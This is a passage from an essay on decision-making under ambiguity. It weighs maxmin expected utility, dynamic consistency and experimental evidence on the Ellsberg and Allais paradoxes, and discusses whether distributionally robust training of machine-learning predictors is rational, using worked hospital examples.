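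In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study learning when each hypothesis assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every decision, and nature may choose a distribution from that set in response to the past. They bound how far a learner falls short of the guarantee it could have had if it had known the correct hypothesis from the start. Their results cover robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, but don't address whether the computations are practical.

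### Planning around later choices

Siniscalchi's agent keeps its inconsistent preferences but anticipates them, as Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. Suppose yellow pays, and the agent can either wait for the announcement or take a safe option now that pays 1 on yellow and 1/2 otherwise. An agent that expects to follow its plan waits, because the plan guarantees 2/3, but it then switches to betting on red, which guarantees only 1/3. An agent that foresees the switch takes the safe option, which guarantees 1/2. Siniscalchi shows that preferences over whole decision trees are enough to define this behavior, without treating the agent as several selves playing a game. Planning this way still guarantees less than a binding plan would, and it can lead the agent to refuse information.

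Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, questions whether there is an inconsistency to fix. Consistency concerns the contingencies that an agent actually plans for, and we can't infer those from Ellsberg's preferences. An agent that thinks it may hear nothing can prefer black both originally and in that case, even if it would choose red after hearing "not yellow". Hill proves that if a consistent agent does expect exactly the theorist's announcements, its beliefs must be equivalent to a rectangular set. On this account, an agent refuses information only when receiving it would compromise other information it expected to get. The argument is persuasive for an investor with a vague idea of what news may come. It is less useful to an engineer who has specified both the sequence of observations and a set that is not rectangular, because the conflict is then part of the design.

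### When the problem does not arise

A hospital that trains a predictor once and installs it permanently makes only one choice, so no later preference can conflict with its plan. The predictor will read many scans, but the hospital doesn't choose the parameters again. The same holds for a reinforcement learning policy that engineers compute in advance and run unchanged, even if its actions depend on what it observes. Siniscalchi mentions delegating choices to a machine as one way to commit.

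The problem returns if the system recomputes its worst case as it runs, or if the hospital chooses today's predictor assuming it will later retrain in a particular way. In the two-day example, F is a good choice for the first day only if the hospital will use H on the second.

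## Does machine learning need ambiguity aversion to be rational?

The hospital that has seen 3 rare scans in 30 has a best estimate of 0.1 for the rare share, where F loses 1.5 per scan and G loses 2. But its 95% interval extends to 0.256, so it installs G. It makes this choice only once, so no later preference can conflict with it. A critic can still ask why the hospital accepts a higher expected loss under its own best estimate. If its only reason is that it dislikes unknown odds, the choice is sensible only to the extent that this dislike is sensible.

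### The case for a single probability

Pawitan and Lee (2021) point out in *On rereading Savage* that a politician's chance of re-election and a fair coin's chance of heads are the same kind of thing to anyone who accepts Savage's axioms. Under these axioms, the hospital should choose F if the expected share is 0.1, whether that figure comes from thirty scans or a full census.

Savage motivated the sure-thing principle with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. He would buy whichever party he knew would win, so he should buy now. Applied to the three-color urn, the same reasoning says that someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Ellsberg's subjects can answer that adding yellow hedges a bet on black. They thereby reject the businessman's assumption that a plan's value depends only on the value of its parts taken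 separately.

Adam Elga tried to do without that assumption in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). An agent is offered two bets on a hypothesis, one right after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses 10 if the hypothesis is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 if it is true and loses 10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so Elga holds that a rational agent will not turn down both. Yet many decision rules for sets of probabilities allow an agent to turn down both.

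Suppose the agent's probabilities for the hypothesis run from 0.1 to 0.8. A maxmin agent that evaluates each bet separately values A at −5 and B at −7.5, and declines both. But if it plans ahead, it takes both. Once it holds A, accepting B guarantees 5, while declining B leaves it with a worst-case expected value of −5. It foresees that it will accept B, so it accepts A. Elga's example therefore counts against evaluating each decision in isolation, as the hospital did when it chose predictors for two wards separately, but it doesn't show that maxmin agents that plan ahead are irrational.

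### Would a reflective person be embarrassed?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), published the next year as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. Under this test, a choice is rational for someone if hearing it analyzed, with no new information, doesn't make them regret it. People who judge an event to be less likely than one of its special cases fail the test, because they typically recognize the error once someone explains it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices also fail, once people see what those choices lead to over several steps.

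Their main example adds a price to the three-color urn. A correct bet pays 10 units of utility. Before the draw, the agent can pay S to make yellow a winning color as well. After the draw, it learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on red or black. If the agent always carries out its original plan, it pays when S = 3, because paying and then betting on black guarantees an expected utility of 20/3 − 3 = 3.67, compared with 3.33 from not paying and betting on red. At S = 4, paying guarantees only 2.67, so the agent doesn't pay. After learning that the ball is not yellow, it therefore bets on black if the price was 3 and on red if the price was 4. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this sensitivity to a sunk cost, an error that economics courses teach students to avoid.

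That label is a little unfair, because the money already spent doesn't change the bet. If the agent had paid 3 and received nothing, it would still bet on red, since subtracting the same amount from every outcome never changes a maxmin ranking. The bet changes because yellow would have paid. The real problem is that a payoff that is no longer possible still affects the choice.

An agent that updates every distribution by Bayes' rule avoids this but may abandon its plan. Suppose it can bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay a small fee for a bet that wins on yellow and lets it choose red or black if it hears "not yellow". If it doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, it pays the fee planning to choose black, but chooses red when it hears "not yellow". It then wins on the same colors as the free bet but has paid the fee, so it does worse whatever color comes up.

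Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, agrees that this last agent is irrational, and also has misgivings about letting impossible payoffs matter. But he defends an agent that foresees its changes of mind and plans around them, even if it sometimes turns down free information. He accepts the regret test but applies it earlier, so that people hear every argument and revise their preferences before theorists study them. If someone still prefers the known urn, he argues, a theorist who finds this embarrassing is expressing a personal taste.

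Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated a comparison with smokers who throw away their cigarettes. They consider that kind of commitment rational because nobody can reason away a physical craving, whereas people can change their model of uncertainty because it is a mental construct. Siniscalchi replies that brain processes produce both the craving and the preference, and that someone who is free to drop the model but keeps the preference evidently holds it sincerely.

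This reply is a reasonable defense of people, though it makes the test easy to pass, since someone who never understood the analysis won't regret their choice either. It is much less useful for machines, because a trained agent has no considered preferences to respect. An engineer chose its objective and can choose another if the agent starts refusing free information, so the engineer needs a reason for the objective other than the agent's preferences.

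### When the evidence supports no number

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler offer such a reason in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* They argue that rational beliefs need justification as well as consistency, and that without enough information, any choice of a single probability is arbitrary. It can then be more rational to admit that one has no probability than to invent one, even if this means being less consistent. Savage himself limited his theory to "small worlds", in which a person can think through all the relevant possibilities in advance.

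The first premise is plausible for a disease that doctors identified last month, but not for one with a thousand scans on record. A Bayesian can also question whether a single probability hides how well founded it is. Two beliefs about the rare share can both average 0.1, with one spread widely and the other narrowly. Ten new scans will move the first much more than the second. The Bayesian therefore keeps track of the difference, but doesn't let it affect today's choice between F and G. Gilboa and his coauthors think it may affect that choice, though their premises alone don't determine how.

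The philosopher James Joyce made a related case in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), arguing that an exact probability can express opinions that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and treats every bias as equally likely. They must then assign a probability of exactly 17/101 to getting fewer than 17 heads in a hundred tosses, which is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Knowing nothing about the coin's bias doesn't seem to support such a specific opinion.

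The same complaint applies to sets, though. A range from 0.05 to 0.3 has two exact endpoints, and the hospital may have no better grounds for them than for a single number. Making the set as wide as possible doesn't help, because the hospital then can't learn from its data. If it starts with every beta distribution over the rare share, after 3 rare scans in 30 the updated set still includes a distribution with a mean of 0.01 and another with a mean of 0.99. To learn anything, the hospital has to exclude some distributions in advance, which also takes judgment.

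Joyce's argument is also about belief, and deriving worst-case choice from it requires another step. A hospital could hold the whole range from 0.05 to 0.3 as its opinion and still act on the midpoint, 0.175, which means installing F.

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2010), Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler derive maxmin expected utility from two notions of rationality. They call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the person that it is wrong. Objective rationality gives an incomplete ranking of acts, and subjective rationality a complete one. One act ranks objectively above another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in a set. Two conditions link the rankings. Consistency requires the subjective ranking to respect every objective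 judgment, and caution requires the agent to choose a constant act over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good. With some standard axioms, these conditions imply that the subjective ranking is maxmin expected utility over the same set. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues later adapted this two-ranking structure for their own criterion.

Consistency is hard to fault, so the case for worst-case choice depends on caution. With shares from 0.05 to 0.3, the hospital can't convince others that either F or G is better. Under caution, it chooses G because G's loss is constant. Under the opposite condition, choosing the uncertain act unless the constant one is objectively better, it would judge F by its lowest expected loss, 1.25, and choose F. An optimist who follows that condition respects every objective judgment, and so does a Bayesian who acts on a single share from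 the range. Each could say that nobody has convinced them they are wrong. The theorem is therefore a good argument that worst-case choice is permissible, but a weak argument that it is required.

### Do people accept the axioms once they understand them?

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried something like the regret test on people in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 subjects a version of Allais's problem, showed them an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. The most common pattern of choices still violated the sure-thing principle. The choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small for much statistical analysis.

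Researchers later repeated the test with 147 subjects and real money. Before reading any argument, 60 violated the principle. Of these, 32 complied after reading the case for it. Of the 87 who had complied at first, 33 violated it after reading Allais's argument, so the total barely changed, from 60 to 61. But the argument for the principle removed most of the violations that nobody defends, and Allais's argument led to more of the kind he called reasonable.

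Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result more favorable to Savage in 2022 by asking subjects about the axiom before they made their choices. 83% of subjects wanted their choices to obey the sure-thing principle, and 75% of those then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34% of those who had violated it changed their choices, 16% gave up the axiom, and half did neither.

These results refute the claim that everyone who hears the case for the principle will accept it. They can't show that the people who reject it are right, because a persuasive argument for a bad rule would also change some minds. The odds in Allais's problem are known, so the larger experiment provides little evidence about ambiguity.

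In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) studied ambiguity more directly by having 142 subjects bet on the color of a ball drawn from each of four urns. Every urn held ten balls, each of them red or black.

| Urn | Contents | Chance of a correct bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five of each color | 1/2 |
| 2 | Unknown proportions | Unknown |
| 3 | Number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10 | 1/2 |
| 4 | All red or all black, with equal chances | 1/2 |

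Subjects named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A correct bet paid 2 Canadian dollars for 104 subjects and 20 for the other 38. Someone who multiplies the probabilities correctly, and cares only about the resulting chance of winning, will price urns 1, 3 and 4 equally. Of the 28 subjects who priced urns 1 and 2 equally, 22 did this, compared with one of the 114 who priced urns 1 and 2 differently.

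Al-Najjar and Weinstein take this as evidence that ambiguity aversion is a mistake by people who can't combine probabilities. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Halevy's 114 subjects include some who preferred the unknown urn. Both classifications also require exactly equal prices, so a subject who sets prices carelessly will tend to fail both. Later experiments found a looser connection. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, most ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to combine known odds correctly. Almost a quarter of those who combined them correctly were not neutral, and all of them were among the more quantitatively skilled subjects. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most students and policy makers combined known odds correctly when the problem was simple enough.

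The usual version of maxmin expected utility treats known odds correctly and is averse only to unknown ones, so a maxmin agent would price Halevy's urns 1, 3 and 4 equally and urn 2 lower. At most one of the 142 subjects did that. Most of them made a mistake that a DRO algorithm doesn't make, so the mistake isn't evidence against the algorithm, though the subjects' aversion doesn't support it either. Bariletto and colleagues, writing for machine-learning researchers in 2025, call neutrality toward ambiguity undesirable, partly because it conflicts with how people have been observed to choose. Those observations are a weak basis for deciding how to train a model, since so few people seem to choose as maxmin expected utility predicts.

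### Guarantees and adversaries

A learner can have other reasons for training against the worst case, and the objections to ambiguity aversion may not apply to them. Statisticians most often cite the guarantee it gives on expected loss. With 3 rare scans in 30, the hospital can report that F's expected loss is at most 2.28, using a method that gives valid bounds in at least about 95% of samples. The method has this property whatever the user's attitude to ambiguity.

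Having a guarantee for every model does not by itself give a reason to choose the model with the best guarantee. The hospital could install F and report its bound of 2.28. To prefer G, it needs a reason to care about the bound itself. It might have one if it must keep staff on call in proportion to the loss it has certified. If each unit of certified loss costs more than about 1.8 units of loss in staffing, the 0.28 by which F's bound exceeds G's outweighs F's advantage of 0.5 at the estimated share. Installing G then minimizes the hospital's expected total cost, which is consistent with Savage's axioms. Without a reason like this, choosing the lowest bound amounts to maxmin expected utility and has the same problems.

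The case of a real adversary is stronger, and even the critics accept it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a useful habit misapplied in the laboratory. Elsewhere, people who offer bets often know more about the odds or can influence them, so it is sensible to be wary. Suppose a competing clinic gains when the hospital's predictor does badly. The clinic decides which patients to refer to the hospital, and can set the rare share anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3 after seeing which predictor is in use. If the hospital installs F, the share will be 0.3 and F will lose 2.5. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer who understands the clinic's incentives will therefore install G.

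This defense depends on what the opponent wants. If the clinic were paid for each rare case it referred, it would send 30% rare scans no matter which predictor the hospital used. The predictor H, which does worst when rare scans are scarce, would then have a loss of 2.0, but its DRO score would still be 2.5. The right way to update can also depend on when the opponent can move, as in work by Emre Ozdenoren and James Peck that Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite.

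The usual objections to ambiguity aversion are much weaker when an opponent will respond to the learner's plan, because committing to a plan, or even avoiding information, can then be sensible. Designers of spam filters and fraud detectors can therefore often defend ambiguity aversion this way. The defense doesn't cover a referral center that gets unusual cases because other doctors send it their difficult patients. Those doctors aren't trying to make the predictor fail, and the hospital would do better to estimate the new share of difficult cases than to assume the worst possible share.

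### Requirements, regularization and curved losses

A regulator may demand worst-case performance. If it licenses only predictors whose expected loss is at most 2 at every share from 0.05 to 0.3, F is excluded, and even a hospital certain that its share is 10% must install G. But the requirement may justify less than full DRO. With a limit of 2.5, F would also qualify. A hospital that expected a share of 0.1 should then install F, because minimizing the worst case would raise its expected loss by 0.5 per scan. Under such a rule, a hospital should choose the predictor with the lowest average loss among those that meet the limit.

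It may then be rational for the regulator to set such a limit. Because the limit holds at every share, the regulator doesn't have to decide whose estimate to trust, and manufacturers can't pick a convenient one. People who disagree about the share can still agree that G never loses more than 2, even if they disagree about whether G is better than F. However, the rule leads to worse results at sites with few rare scans. If the client is instead a private one who simply dislikes ambiguity, the engineer is carrying out the client's wishes, and every objection to ambiguity aversion applies to the client.

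Many practitioners would defend robust training only by saying that it gives better results on new data. This defense needs no ambiguity aversion, because average performance is what an ambiguity-neutral agent cares about. Caution can lower the average loss when the sample is small. Suppose the hospital has seen six scans, one of them rare, and began with a uniform belief about the share of rare scans.

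| Sample | ERM | Bayesian with a uniform prior | DRO with a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rare scan in 6 | F | G | G |
| 3 rare scans in 30 | F | F | G |

With the smaller sample, the Bayesian expects a share of 0.25, so DRO's choice of G is also best on average. With the larger sample, the Bayesian expects a share of 0.125. At that share, F loses 1.625 per scan, which is 0.375 less than DRO's choice loses.

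This defense therefore holds only when DRO improves average performance. When validation on held-out data selects a radius of zero, as it did for the portfolio problem that Gotoh and colleagues studied, a user who cares about the average should stop using DRO. Other regularizers may do as well or better. A radius chosen for average performance also usually lacks the worst-case guarantee that made DRO attractive.

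The remaining defense is that a robust objective may be ordinary expected utility with a more curved loss. By Strzalecki's theorem, this defense works for a KL penalty but not for other variational criteria, such as maxmin over a set or CVaR. It also assumes that the predictor doesn't randomize. When it applies, it answers every objection based on Savage's axioms, because the user satisfies them.

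But it also commits the user to something that is easy to check. At λ = 2, the user must consider an even chance of losing 0 or 6, with known odds, to be as bad as a certain loss of

$$2\log\!\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e^{3}\right) = 4.7.$$

The gamble's average loss is only 3. A hospital that would rather take the gamble than lose 4 for certain can't say that the exponential is just how it measures harm. It must have another reason for the penalty, most likely distrust of the data.

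The hospital in this section's opening example may have none of these reasons to choose G. Nobody is manipulating its referrals, no rule forbids F, its loss measures harm correctly, and it expects G to do worse on average. To justify G, it needs something like the caution condition. It can fairly say that thirty scans are not conclusive and that it prefers the predictor whose loss it knows, but its patients could reasonably ask why they should accept an additional expected loss of 0.375 or more per scan.

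### One predictor or a sequence of choices

The objections to ambiguity aversion don't weigh equally on a predictor that a hospital trains once and on an agent that keeps choosing.

| Objection | One predictor, trained once | An agent that chooses repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| It abandons its plan | No later choice, so no conflict | A risk unless the set is rectangular or the agent can commit |
| It avoids free information | Possible only when the hospital decides whether to collect more data | Possible before any observation that would spoil a hedge |
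| It turns down a pair of good bets | Possible if the hospital trains separate predictors that face the same unknown share | Possible whenever the agent evaluates each step alone |
| It does worse on its own best estimate | Applies | Applies at every step, though learning may shrink the set |

Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold that someone who adopts a theory of rationality can't choose which of its implications to accept, so if ambiguity aversion leads to absurd behavior over time, it is suspect even for a predictor that makes only one choice. This is a fair point against anyone who defends DRO by appealing to Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, because relying on them for one choice invites questions about the others. An engineer who optimizes for the worst case to get a guarantee or because there is an adversary doesn't rely on those axioms, and can use a different objective for the next problem.

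The other defenses also change when choices repeat. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability for each decision holds for all of twenty independent decisions with only 36% probability, unless the agent widens its ambiguity sets. An adversary can learn from the agent's past choices, and a cautious agent may never collect the data that would make its caution unnecessary.

Suppose a hospital will treat 10,000 patients, one after another. The standard treatment loses 2 per patient. A new one loses the same unknown amount, between 1 and 2.5, for every patient. Trying it on 100 patients would reveal the amount. The trial adds 50 to the total loss if the new treatment loses 2.5 per patient, but if it loses 1, running the trial and then switching to it reduces the total loss by 10,000. An agent that minimizes the worst-case total loss never runs the trial, because the standard treatment guarantees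 a total of 20,000 and the trial could raise this to 20,050. A Bayesian who thought that the new treatment must lose either 1 or 2.5 per patient would run the trial if they gave the smaller loss a probability above 0.5%.
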